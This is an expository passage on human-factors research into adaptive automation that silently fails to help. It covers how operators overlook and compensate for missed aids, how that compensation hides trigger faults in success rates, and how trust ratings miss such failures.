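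People sometimes compare missing aid to an autopilot that disengages unnoticed. The best-known case is Eastern Air Lines flight 401. In December 1972 its crew, approaching Miami, set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet while they dealt with a landing gear light that had failed to come on. The altitude hold disengaged, probably because a pilot pushed against the control column, and the aircraft began to descend slowly. A chime sounded when it left the selected altitude, but none of the crew responded, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing about 100 people.

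The crew of flight 401 had more evidence that help was missing than an operator has with a missed aid, when the help was off before and stays off. The autopilot had been holding the altitude and stopped, the altimeters showed the descent, and a chime sounded, but the crew overlooked the change. The accident therefore shows that people can overlook lost help even when the first premise is false. This makes the conclusion more plausible but does not support the premise.

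Operators may notice that help is missing when the aid responds to a visible event. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision aid can first fail after a run of correct advice. It can give incorrect advice, which exposes the user to automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine instead of one's own analysis. Or it can give no advice, which shows how much the user has come to depend on it. In the second case, a user expecting advice has a good chance of noticing its absence, because the problem itself shows when advice was due.

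Operators can also notice when an adaptive aid with an event trigger fails to start. If defences should come on whenever a particular threat appears, a crew that sees the threat can tell if the defences have not come on. Triggers that measure workload or bodily signals provide no such cue. Workload rises over minutes, so there is no particular moment when the operator would expect the aid to start.

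Late aid does produce a signal when it arrives. The operator sees the help come on, which looks like success. Only someone who knew when it should have come on could tell that it was late.

### Knowing the rule and the reading

To tell whether the software should be on, the drone operator would need to know that it should be on when he or she caught fewer than 50 percent of map changes, and that the current score was 55 percent. A designer could teach the rule in a sentence, but even a well-trained operator cannot work out the score without a display, because that would require counting the map changes he or she had failed to see.

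Physiological triggers make missing help even harder to notice, because the reading is a classifier's output, which operators cannot feel. Operators already lose track of simpler things, such as which mode the automation is in, according to research Vogl cites on mode awareness in complex automated systems.

However, the premise is too strong. None of the participants in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* knew the rule or the reading, but they still rated the badly timed system lower. Someone who expects help when struggling and doesn't get it has reason to be suspicious. This requires only a sense of one's own difficulty and a general idea of what the system is for.

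Operators who suspect a fault whenever the work feels difficult will often be wrong, because a system meant to protect performance should not step in while performance is fine. They would catch some missed aids but also complain about many correct decisions. Operators can suspect that help is missing without knowing the rule and the reading, but they need these, or something like them, to know that its absence was a fault.

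### Attention, and what complacency explains

The evidence about attention comes from people monitoring automation that is running. Researchers call their lapses in attention complacency. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance because the person wrongly assumes the system is in a satisfactory state.

Parasuraman and colleagues' second experiment used automation with a fixed level of help. Twenty-four adults did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while software watched the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the fault on the gauge and press a key. If the participant missed it too, the fault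 corrected itself after ten seconds, leaving no later sign of it.

For half the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 of 16 for some and 9 of 16 for others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels. All the participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the people whose software varied caught significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block they caught over 80 percent, while the other group's rate stayed low. Both groups had found the faults easily during practice, when they did the whole job by hand. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether the constant software was good or poor.

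Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and encountering it again in the same way reinforces that view. Software that behaves consistently gives them no reason to revise that view, even if it consistently misses seven faults out of 16.

For the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the researchers shut the software off. The red light presumably never came on during this time, so participants could have inferred that the software had stopped working. Those who had used constant software caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others. This is the closest the experiment comes to studying missing help, but the researchers measured how many faults people caught, not whether they realised that the software was off.

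The experiment supports the third premise only in part. It shows that people with two other tasks neglect a third task that a machine seems to be handling. O'Hara and Higgins similarly conclude from the wider literature that automation often works separately from the staff responsible for checking it, and that they check it less well when they have other work.

Complacency also requires something the person could have monitored. The participants could have seen the fault by looking at a gauge. But if no display shows what the trigger is doing, even an operator who watches every display perfectly will not see that aid is missing. Calling that operator complacent would be unfair, and telling operators to be more vigilant would not help.

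The third premise is open to doubt too. Overload uses up attention, but it is also when a person most wants help and has the strongest motive to ask where it is. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the job. No experiment seems to have varied workload and measured how often people notice that adaptive help is missing.

### When running automation fails

Much of the literature on automation failure concerns the degree of automation, though its findings may not apply here. Across 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. O'Hara and Higgins give Wickens's explanation that a higher degree of automation relieves people of work, so they attend to other things and lose awareness of what the automation is doing. When it fails, they notice late, and their workload jumps as they try to catch up. Beyond some degree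 of automation, recovery becomes very difficult.

This explanation does not apply to a missed aid. When an adaptive aid fails to come on, the degree of automation is low and the operator is doing the task by hand, so on Wickens's account the operator should be well aware of the task. The trade-off predicts trouble when an active aid fails or suddenly hands work back, but it gives no reason to expect people to overlook help that never started. The 18 experiments address a different problem, so they are not evidence that operators fail to notice missed aids.

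Even when automation is running, its degree may have less effect on how carefully people check than this suggests. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Some worked by hand. Others had an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also recommended repairs, or one that carried out the repairs once the student agreed. Only students with the most automated aid had difficulties when they had to return to manual work, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids.

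In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues looked at why people follow a wrong diagnosis. Some did not check the other readings fully. Some saw readings that contradicted the diagnosis and discounted them. Others called up the contradicting readings but apparently did not take them in, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. This last case matters for missing help because operators may not register relevant information even when it is on the screen.

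Lorenz and colleagues tested people with a simulated spacecraft's fault manager, which gave no support in 10 percent of trials, and reviewers disagree about the results. O'Hara and Higgins, citing a 2001 publication, report that people used to medium and high automation did worse on these trials, and that performance was more consistent at the lowest level, where the system only guided the search for the fault. They conclude that people recover better from failure at lower levels of automation. Manzey and colleagues, citing a 2002 publication, report that people with the most automated version, which acted unless they vetoed it, recovered better than people whose version only diagnosed and recommended. The people with the veto had spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses.

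The two publications may describe the same experiment. Both accounts could be true if the lowest level came out best and the medium level worst, but they would then support rather different advice to designers. Manzey and colleagues also warn that time pressure differed between the versions and that practice had strong effects, so the result is hard to interpret either way. The disagreement matters less here because both accounts concern how well people managed without support, not whether they noticed it was missing. Participants in those trials probably knew very well that the help had not come, because they saw a fault with no diagnosis beside it.

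*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which the automation failed without warning. The 24 drivers used a simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept a constant 50 km/h and steered itself past slower traffic on a two-lane road. In each of eight automated trials, lasting under two minutes, it steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had failed to detect the rider, and it would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

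In half the automated trials, the driver and the automation steered together. The driver could feel the automation's force on the wheel, and the automation could sense the driver's. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver took over. Drivers reacted to the failure sooner when they shared the steering. This fits the idea that people notice failures faster when they are involved in the task, although the researchers had to define a reaction differently in each mode.

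Drivers who reacted later also tended to report more control over the car, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. Shared steering gave both quicker reactions and higher ratings of control, which does not fit one explanation they considered, that feeling in control makes drivers complacent. They also suggest that a late reaction may need a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. If so, a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to how early they noticed the problem.

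The drivers had unusually good conditions for noticing the failure. The researchers had warned them that the system might mishandle objects and that they would need to intervene, the system failed in every trial, and the motorcyclist was in plain view. But the researchers recorded when drivers acted on the wheel, not whether they noticed a failure. A driver who steered around the motorcycle out of habit would therefore produce the same record as one who thought the automation had missed it.

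### The one direct test of failure detection

The best opposing evidence is the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, the only direct test that O'Hara and Higgins found. Participants without professional experience flew a simulated aircraft, doing the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while software monitored the engine.

In one group, software monitored the engines throughout. In a second group, participants took over the monitoring from time to time on a fixed schedule. A third group followed the same schedule, but the software took the job back only if the participant had been monitoring poorly. The researchers measured whether participants noticed when the software failed. Detection was about 66 percent better after a period of manual monitoring.

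This is a large effect, although O'Hara and Higgins do not give the detection rates behind it. If the figure is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 30 to 50 percent, which would still leave half the failures undetected. They treat the result as tentative evidence that adaptive automation helps people detect failures. The result fits the experiment with constant and variable software, since in both, people monitored better when the arrangement changed from time to time.

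The result does not obviously extend to aids that fail to come on. In the 1996 study, the software was running and missed a fault that the participant could also have seen. The manual period apparently renewed the participant's attention to the engine. An operator whose aid has failed to come on is already doing the work by hand, so their attention has not lapsed in that way.

As O'Hara and Higgins describe it, the experiment included no case in which the software failed to take the job back from someone in the third group who was monitoring poorly. That would have been a missed aid, and the researchers could have tested whether the person noticed.

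Manual periods might make missing help harder to notice. In a system that hands work back and forth, the operator gets used to stretches without help, and a stretch caused by a faulty trigger looks like any other. An operator of fixed automation who suddenly has to do everything by hand has a much clearer sign that something is wrong. On the other hand, someone who has worked both with and without the aid may recognise sooner that the work has become too much to do alone. Nobody seems to have tested which of these happens.

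O'Hara and Higgins suggest that a partial failure, in which automation keeps running but loses some of its function, may be harder to detect than a complete one, though none of the studies they reviewed addressed this. A trigger that has become less sensitive is an example. It still turns the aid on during the worst overloads, and each time it does, the operator sees evidence that the system works.

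## How operators make up for missing help and hide the failure

Missing help is also hard to see because operators usually get the work done anyway. The drone operator left messages unanswered but identified every target by hand, so an engineer who checked the labels afterwards would probably find nothing wrong. This is silent compensation, in which the operator does the aid's work without reporting or noticing that the aid failed.

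Silent compensation differs from a deliberate takeover, in which the operator judges that the automation is failing and takes over its job. It also differs from ordinary manual work, in which no help was due. Silent compensation and ordinary manual work can involve identical key presses, so an observer can tell them apart only by asking whether the system should have helped, given its purpose. Some good outcomes are luck. In the drone simulation by Gartenberg and colleagues, a hazard could jump out of a drone's path before the drone reached it, even if nobody had noticed it.

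Some operators don't report missing help because they never realise it was due. Others realise it but don't report it, perhaps because they don't have time. The failure goes unnoticed only in the first case, but the designers don't hear about it in either.

### Where the cost shows first

The psychologist Bob Hockey's 1997 compensatory control model explains how people keep up their performance under strain. According to the summary in *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, people do well-practised work more or less automatically when stress is low. When an "effort monitor" in the mind registers that the demands exceed this automatic control, a higher level of control steps in and may mobilise extra effort to protect the main task. Effort is limited, so this works only for a time. Meanwhile, performance outside the main task can slip, which Hockey called latent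 decrements. People neglect peripheral tasks or fall back on mental shortcuts, and in military settings their mood or teamwork may suffer.

The extra effort also makes people less comfortable. In *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, which builds on Hockey's model, people keep up their performance by sacrificing bodily comfort and good mood. Szalma and Teo (2012) use a related model in which comfort declines before performance does, so people report more stress and workload while they are still performing well.

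These models predict that the drone operator will start to find the work hard and leave messages unanswered before any target gets a wrong label. An engineer who looks only at the labels will miss these early signs.

Extra effort does not always protect performance on the main task. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, badly timed help was associated with both higher effort and fewer correct answers on a quiz. The quiz had no side task for people to neglect, which may be why the extra effort did not keep their scores up.

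*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports a clearer case of good outcomes hiding a problem. Drivers merged from an on-ramp alongside a car that was sometimes automated, without knowing whether a person was driving it. Outcomes differed only slightly from those of merges between two human drivers, and collision risk did not rise significantly. But workload and perceived safety differed substantially, and the researchers concluded that outcome measures alone would have made the automated car look as good as a human driver. The participants were sharing the road with the automation rather than supervising it, so the study supports the point about measurement but does not show anyone making up for a missing aid.

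Extra effort also affects what the operator can do later. Earle, Hockey and colleagues, in *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*, tested 28 people in a life-support simulation. They separately varied how many systems participants controlled by hand and how motivated participants were. Fatigue depended on how much effort people committed rather than on the demands of the task. If this holds for operators with missing aids, those who work hardest to make up for the missing help, and so hide the failure best, will be the most tired at the end of the shift.

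### What a success rate leaves out

A short formula shows how much of a failure the operator can hide. Let *h* be the share of needed aids that the system delivers in time, and let *c* be the share of the remaining cases that the operator covers. Late aids count as missed, because by definition they do not affect the outcome. If every delivered aid succeeds, then:

observed success = *h* + (1 − *h*)*c*

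In 100 cases where help is due, a system with *h* = 0.80, the same rate as the detector in the earlier illustration, delivers help in 80 and misses 20. An operator with *c* = 0.90 covers 18 of those 20. The recorded success rate is then 98 percent, although the aid delivered help in only 80 percent of cases.

| Success rate in the record | Operator covers 90% of missed aids | Operator covers 50% of missed aids |
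|---|---|---|
| System delivers 80% of needed aids | 98% | 90% |
| System delivers 60% of needed aids | 96% | 80% |

With the better operator, the success rate falls by just two points when the trigger deteriorates from 80 to 60 percent. In general, a change in *h* changes the success rate by only (1 − *c*) times as much, so a bad trigger affects the success rate less when operators are more capable. If operators succeeded every time the aid failed to come on, the success rate would be 100 percent even for a system that never helped anyone.

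So nobody can work out *h* from the success rate. A system that delivered half the needed aids would also have a 98 percent success rate if operators succeeded in 96 percent of the remaining cases. The rate also makes the aid look more useful than it is. If the operator would have succeeded in 90 percent of all cases without aid, the aid has added only eight percentage points.

An investigator can also mistake the two failures in the first example for human error, because the aid was off and the operator was doing the task by hand.

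The formula doesn't account for delivered aids sometimes failing, which lowers the success rate. It also uses an average for *c*, although operators probably cover easy cases more often than hard ones.

To separate *h* from *c*, an engineer needs the times at which the aid came on, a record of who did each piece of work, and a list of the cases in which help was due, made without reference to the trigger or to how each case turned out. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had all three in the air traffic simulation they used for *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They scripted every conflict between aircraft, and an event log recorded whether the participant or the automation resolved it. In real work, the list of cases is the hardest to obtain, because a log may show that a controller told an aircraft to climb but not whether software should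 have done so first.

### Effort that keeps the trigger from firing

With fixed automation, compensation hides a failure but does not cause more of them. With adaptive automation, it may also cause more failures, because some triggers measure the performance that the operator is working to protect. The argument that follows is inferred from Hockey's model and from how performance triggers work, since no published experiment appears to have measured the effect.

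*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) lists reaction time and lane deviation among the measures a system can use to infer an operator's mental state. Suppose a car turns on steering help when the driver wanders too far from the centre of the lane. A tired driver concentrates harder and stays near the centre, so the help does not come on and the driver has to keep concentrating. When the driver can no longer keep up the effort, the car wanders, and by then the help may be too late.

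Whether operators hide the failure depends on which task the trigger measures. People under strain tend to protect the main task and let side tasks slip, so a trigger that scores a side task should fire while the main task is still safe. The gauge in the air traffic simulation by Kaber and colleagues worked this way. The drone operator went without help because the software scored the map task, which the operator kept up with while neglecting the radio. A designer therefore has to predict which task operators will sacrifice, and they may not all sacrifice the same one.

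Physiological triggers should avoid this problem because extra effort tends to cause bodily changes. Szalma and Teo list heightened arousal and stress hormone release among the signs of compensation, so an operator who tries harder should become more likely to get help. But bodily signals are ambiguous, so a designer who avoids the problem this way may have to accept a noisier trigger.

The problem may grow if engineers tune the system on its own logs. Suppose they label each case by how it turned out. In the 100 cases above, the aid came on in 80 and stayed off in 20. Of those 20, 18 ended well, so the engineers label them as cases where nobody needed help and count only the two bad outcomes as missed aids. The trigger then appears to have caught 80 of 82 cases, or about 98 percent, when it caught 80 of 100.

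If the engineers train the next version on these labels, it will learn to stay off in situations like the 18. If its true rate fell to 60 percent and operators still covered 90 percent of the rest, the same method would give 60 of 64, or about 94 percent. The aid would also come on less often, which the engineers might take for an improvement because it would disturb operators less.

The ordinary rule in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* had a mild version of this problem. When a participant declined an offer of help and then answered correctly, the next offer became less likely, however hard the participant had worked for the answer. Success is even weaker evidence that operators didn't need help when their aid never comes on, because, unlike these participants, they had no chance to accept it.

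### What decides whether the operator succeeds

An operator's *c* can change. The best evidence about what changes it comes from two air traffic control experiments at the University of Western Australia, both using automation with a fixed level of help. The researchers studied "return-to-manual performance", which is how well and quickly people do a task by hand when the automation fails to do it.

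In a 2025 experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, 204 students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them off and prevented conflicts. Half had higher-degree automation, which resolved conflicts by telling one aircraft to climb. The other half had lower-degree automation, which highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the student to judge whether the two would come too close. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts across three half-hour sessions and missed the same six. The screen still showed the automation as active when it missed a conflict.

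Every three minutes the researchers paused the task and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. They used the last two sets of ratings before each missed conflict to predict whether the student would resolve it and how fast.

Students resolved about as many of the missed conflicts with either version, but took 12.1 seconds longer with the higher degree of help. Workload had more effect on whether they succeeded at all. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve the conflict. Each extra point of fatigue made success 1.40 times less likely, and each extra point of trust made it 1.36 times more likely. The researchers suggest that the effect of trust may reflect a better sense of what the automation would catch. These figures come from a logistic model, so they presumably describe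 odds. If so, one more point of workload would lower an 80 percent chance of resolving a conflict to about 70 percent.

These effects may not be stable. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), which reports the earlier experiment, found no effect of workload. Rising trust slowed people's responses if their trust was already average or high, and rising fatigue sped up the responses of those who were less tired than most. The 2025 experiment repeated the higher-degree condition with the same number of students and did not reproduce the trust or fatigue results. The researchers note that the later group was more tired and reported more workload, which may explain part of the difference. They say more research is needed to establish which states predict performance.

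The experiments differ in two ways from a situation in which an adaptive aid never comes on. The students knew they had to watch for missed conflicts, so many of their interventions were probably deliberate. Their automation had also been working until it failed. The lower-degree version is closer to a missing aid because students still judged conflicts themselves. In that group alone, an extra point of workload made success about half as likely and slowed the response by 5.76 seconds. However, the researchers found no evidence overall that the effects of workload, fatigue or trust differed between the two versions.

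If the workload result holds, *c* falls when operators are busiest, which is when most adaptive aids are meant to turn on. Making up for one failure may also make the next harder to cover. Griffiths and colleagues note that compensatory effort can reduce people's capacity for later demands, and in their 2025 experiment, fatigue after effort predicted failure.

Studies of long periods of work support this. Hinss and colleagues describe one in which people did an attention task for 35 minutes. They became worse at deliberately directing their attention, but not at responding to things that caught it. When an aid is missing, no alert catches operators' attention, so they depend on the ability that got worse. Hinss and colleagues also describe a study in which professional train drivers worked simulated eight-hour shifts. Moderately tired drivers made more errors of commission, such as braking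 more than necessary. Extremely tired drivers no longer did this but omitted far more actions they should have taken.

### Workarounds on the road

Outside the laboratory, safety drivers may have the most experience of covering for imperfect automation. They supervise self-driving cars during tests on public roads. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China who had worked across eight companies. The cars did most of the driving, but the drivers had to judge whether the car could handle each situation and take over before anything went wrong. The automation was fixed rather than adaptive, and the drivers knew it was faulty.

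Most of their compensation was therefore deliberate, and the car recorded each takeover so that engineers could look for defects. But taking over also limited what engineers could learn, because the automation in most of the cars shut down once the driver intervened, and nobody could see what it would have done next. One driver said his company wanted him to take over less readily, because engineers could not learn exactly how the car misbehaved if he stepped in at the first odd movement. Another company told its drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Even with the same car, the two companies would probably record different faults.

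One driver admitted that on an empty road he occasionally left the car alone when it behaved strangely, to see what it would do, though he knew he shouldn't. But 21 of the 26 drivers said they preferred to take control in risky situations, even if the car's decision might be right. So drivers probably took over in some cases where the car would not have failed.

Drivers also compensated in ways that an engineer counting takeovers would miss. Twenty-four of the 26 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving by hand. The companies programmed their cars to be very cautious, so the cars often stopped, and drivers had to watch behind them to avoid being hit from the rear.

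Embarrassment could also lead drivers to hide faults. When other road users blamed them for something the car had done, some took over to cover up its deficiencies. These drivers knew what had gone wrong, but an engineer would struggle to tell their takeovers from those made for safety.

Chu and colleagues warn that their sample was small and that the drivers may have held back criticism or been reluctant to admit lapses at work. The interviews cannot establish how often any of this happens, but they show that supervisors can keep a test drive safe while making the record of the automation's faults less complete.

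### Whether compensation is a problem at all

A reasonable objection is that designers know automation is imperfect and keep an operator in the system to deal with whatever it misses. An operator who makes up for 18 of 20 missed aids is doing the job well, and an adaptive system that misses some aids may still be better than one that constantly interrupts.

The objection is right about the outcome, since nobody should want the drone operator to mislabel targets so that engineers can find a bad threshold. It is less convincing about the system. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites the scholar Stilgoe in arguing that people's workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators and sustain an illusion of reliability. This is an argument, not a measurement, but the formula shows how large the illusion could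 be.

Compensation is also least dependable when operators need it most. Suppose 10 of the 100 cases occur under extreme load, and operators cover only half of the missed aids in those cases and 90 percent in the rest. If the system delivers aid in 80 percent of cases under both conditions, the overall success rate is 97.2 percent instead of 98. That small drop hides that a tenth of the cases account for more than a third of the bad outcomes. Managers who rely on the average would have little reason to doubt either the aid or the operators' ability to do without it.

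Operators who report missing help can protect the outcome without hiding the fault, but a report helps only if someone acts on it. One of the safety drivers had reported a fault at an intersection several times, and the car still repeated it whenever it approached that intersection.

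## What trust ratings record when failures go unseen

Operators seldom report help that did not come, so a designer may instead ask how much they trust the system. These ratings may not reveal a bad trigger. People usually trust a system less after they have seen it fail, but when the system does not provide aid it should have, operators often have no sign of the failure.

### Calibrated trust and false trust

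Calibrated trust matches how reliable the automation is. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) takes this idea from a 1987 paper by Muir. False trust is higher than the automation's record warrants because the operator did not notice some of its failures. For example, an operator has false trust if the system delivers 80 percent of needed aids but the operator believes it delivers nearly all of them.

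People can start out trusting a system too much for other reasons, such as believing an optimistic salesman, but a few visible failures should correct that. False trust is harder to correct because the failures that should have lowered it have already happened unnoticed.

Over-reliance is a behavior, and false trust is a belief that makes it more likely. People can over-rely on an adaptive aid even while it is off. The drone operator, for example, might accept a fifth drone because they believe the software will step in if the work becomes too much. But an operator short of time might over-rely even on a system they distrust.

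Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey suggest in *Misuse of automation* (2010) how complacency can build up with trust. Each time an aid gives good advice, the user trusts it a little more and makes less effort to check it. If nothing goes wrong, the user learns that checking was unnecessary and checks even less. Complacency can therefore produce false trust, because people who have stopped checking overlook failures they could have seen. But even a perfectly vigilant operator can have false trust if no display shows what the trigger is doing.

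High trust in an imperfect aid may be well founded. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) cites a meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation improves performance when its reliability is above about 70 percent and may harm it below that. An operator who knows that an aid misses one case in five and values it anyway is not mistaken. This operator and one with false trust might both rate the system 8 out of 10, and the ratings alone would not distinguish them.

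### Trust in the advice and trust in the trigger

The operator of an adaptive system can reasonably trust the target recognition software to label vehicles correctly but doubt that it will come on when needed, or the reverse. Similarly, research on alarms has found that frequent false alarms make people less willing to act when an alarm sounds, while frequent misses make them less willing to relax when it is silent.

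Yang and colleagues used the two trust questionnaires that researchers commonly use. The longer one, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, has 12 items. Respondents rate how far they agree that the aid is deceptive, underhanded or harmful, that they are suspicious of its "intents, actions, or outputs", and that it is dependable and reliable.

The other scale, by Muir and Moray, has eight items in Yang and colleagues' version. Respondents rate how well they can predict the aid's behaviour from moment to moment, how consistently it responds to similar circumstances, how much they can count on it to do its job, and how much they trust it to respond accurately.

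Neither questionnaire has an item specifically on whether help comes when the operator needs it. An operator answering the items about dependability or about doing its job might be thinking of the trigger, but might equally be thinking of the labels. The items on predictability and similar circumstances come closest to describing a trigger, but a trigger that failed the same way every time would score well on both.

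An operator who gives a high score may therefore be judging the advice accurately without ever having considered the trigger. A designer would be wrong to take that score as evidence that help arrives on time.

### How trust changes after each success and failure

Most studies measure trust once, at the end, but Yang and colleagues measured it after every trial to see how single events change it. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures, chose the one they thought they had seen before, and received a recommendation from an automated aid. They then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

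The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how imperfect. The table shows how much trust changed, on average, after each combination of answers. Two other combinations were too rare to analyse.

| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
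| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust two to four times as much as a success raised it. The size of the loss also depended on the outcome. When people had chosen the correct picture and the aid then recommended a wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the aid and by 3.7 if they kept their own choice. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. They find it disconcerting because the aid's advice was equally wrong in both cases.

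The person's own ability also seemed to matter. When both the aid and the final choice were wrong, people lost more trust if their first choice had been right (5.0 points) than if it had been wrong (4.2). This difference was only marginally significant (p = .07).

The people who ignored bad advice and chose correctly are the closest in this experiment to operators who make up for a failing aid. Their trust still fell by 3.7 points, but they knew that the aid had failed. There were only two pictures to choose from, so anyone who learned whether their own choice was correct could work out whether the aid had been right.

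When an operator unknowingly compensates for missing aid, no visible failure or bad outcome lowers their trust. It seems trust would then stay the same, or even rise a little if the operator credits the system with the good result. Yang and colleagues did not test this, because their participants could identify every failure.

Rough arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each success an operator notices adds 1.5 points to their trust and each failure they notice subtracts 4.3, values near the middle of Yang and colleagues' averages. The system should help 40 times but does so only 24 times. An operator who notices all 16 failures ends up trusting the system about 33 points less than at the start, while one who notices only four ends up trusting it about 19 points more.

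These step sizes come from a picture test and may be quite wrong for other work. The sum also ignores that trust tends to level off as people gain experience with a system, which Yang and colleagues report from their other research. Not everyone's trust behaves like the average, either. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people into three types by how their trust changes, some of whom may depart from the pattern a rational learner would follow.

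The same experiment shows why comparing a trust rating with an aid's reliability cannot identify false trust. After the last trial, people whose aid was 80 percent reliable gave it an average of 73.8 on the single scale, 54.1 on Jian and colleagues' questionnaire and 55.9 on Muir and Moray's. All three measures rose with the aid's reliability, so they can rank systems, but a score of 54 does not mean that people underrated an aid that was right 80 percent of the time.

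### How reliable the system seems

A researcher can avoid this problem by asking operators to estimate reliability as a percentage. Strickland et al. (2024) describe models in which people learn reliability by observing whether automated decisions were correct. An operator who doesn't notice a missed aid makes no such observation.

Suppose again that the system delivers help in 80 of the 100 cases where it is due, and that the operator notices five of the 20 misses. If the operator thinks of the other 15 cases as ordinary manual work and doesn't count them, the system seems to have succeeded in 80 cases out of 85, or about 94 percent. If the operator believes the system rightly judged that no help was needed in those 15 cases and counts them as successes, it seems to have succeeded in 95 cases out of 100.

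If *h* is again the share of needed aids that arrive and *n* is the share of misses the operator notices, perceived reliability is *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*n*) when unnoticed misses are left out of the calculation, and 1 − (1 − *h*)*n* when they count as successes.

| Needed aids that arrive | Misses that the operator notices | Perceived reliability, unnoticed misses not counted | Perceived reliability, unnoticed misses counted as successes |
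|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 25% | 94% | 95% |
| 60% | 25% | 86% | 90% |
| 80% | 10% | 98% | 98% |

If the trigger deteriorates from 80 to 60 percent, the operator who notices a quarter of the misses sees a drop of only five to eight points. The bottom row describes an operator who compensates for 90 percent of missed aids and notices only the misses that end badly. This operator's estimate equals the success rate in the record, so the designer would learn nothing new by asking for it.

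Real operators don't keep such careful counts. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had enough evidence to be confident. Early experience may therefore matter a great deal, and a poor trigger can look perfect at first. With the figures above, an operator has a 5 percent chance of noticing a failure in any one case. About 77 percent of operators would notice no failure in the first five cases, and about 36 percent would notice none in the first 20, although four failures would have occurred on average.

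Reichenbach and colleagues studied what people do when they have not seen an aid fail. They gave 88 engineering students an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. All of the students knew that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start, and the other half received either five or 20 correct ones in a row. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

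Among students who had a long run of correct diagnoses, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell sharply after the failure, to slightly below its starting level. The early failure lowered trust in the comparison group, and 15 correct diagnoses did not fully restore it. The comparison group then checked 97.4 percent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent among students who had seen no failure.

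The final wrong diagnosis misled nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure and two of the 44 who had. Whether the run of correct diagnoses was short or long made no significant difference. Seeing an earlier failure seems to have protected students more than having used the aid only briefly.

The aid in this experiment was fixed, and it failed by giving wrong diagnoses rather than none. The students' high trust was also warranted at that point, because the aid had not yet failed. But an operator who has overlooked every failure has the same experience of the aid as a student who has seen none, and will probably be as poorly prepared for the next failure.

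### When reliability changes and nobody gives feedback

The argument so far predicts that trust stays high when people cannot see failures, but Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). Participants in their online experiments saw a picture for just over a second and judged whether it contained more blue or more orange squares, which were split 51 to 49. Software recommended an answer in each of 300 trials, and participants received no feedback on whether they or the software had been right.

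For one group in the first experiment, the software's reliability fell from 100 to 50 percent in steps of ten points. Trust began high and declined with a delay. For the other group, reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent, but trust still declined, even though the participants' own accuracy improved along with the software's. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70 to 100 percent, and trust rose as well.

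So trust can fall when nobody points out the failures. Participants had some evidence of their own, because they could compare each recommendation with their impression of the picture, and software that is right half the time will often contradict that impression. The quiz experiment suggested that an overloaded operator may get similar evidence from feeling that the work is too hard. But Rittenberg and colleagues' participants had a recommendation to judge in every trial, and an operator has none when the automation fails to provide aid.

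The group whose software improved matters to anyone who repairs a trigger. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after people have worked with an unreliable system. If engineers correct a bad threshold and ratings stay low, the ratings may reflect the old version, so they don't show that the repair failed.

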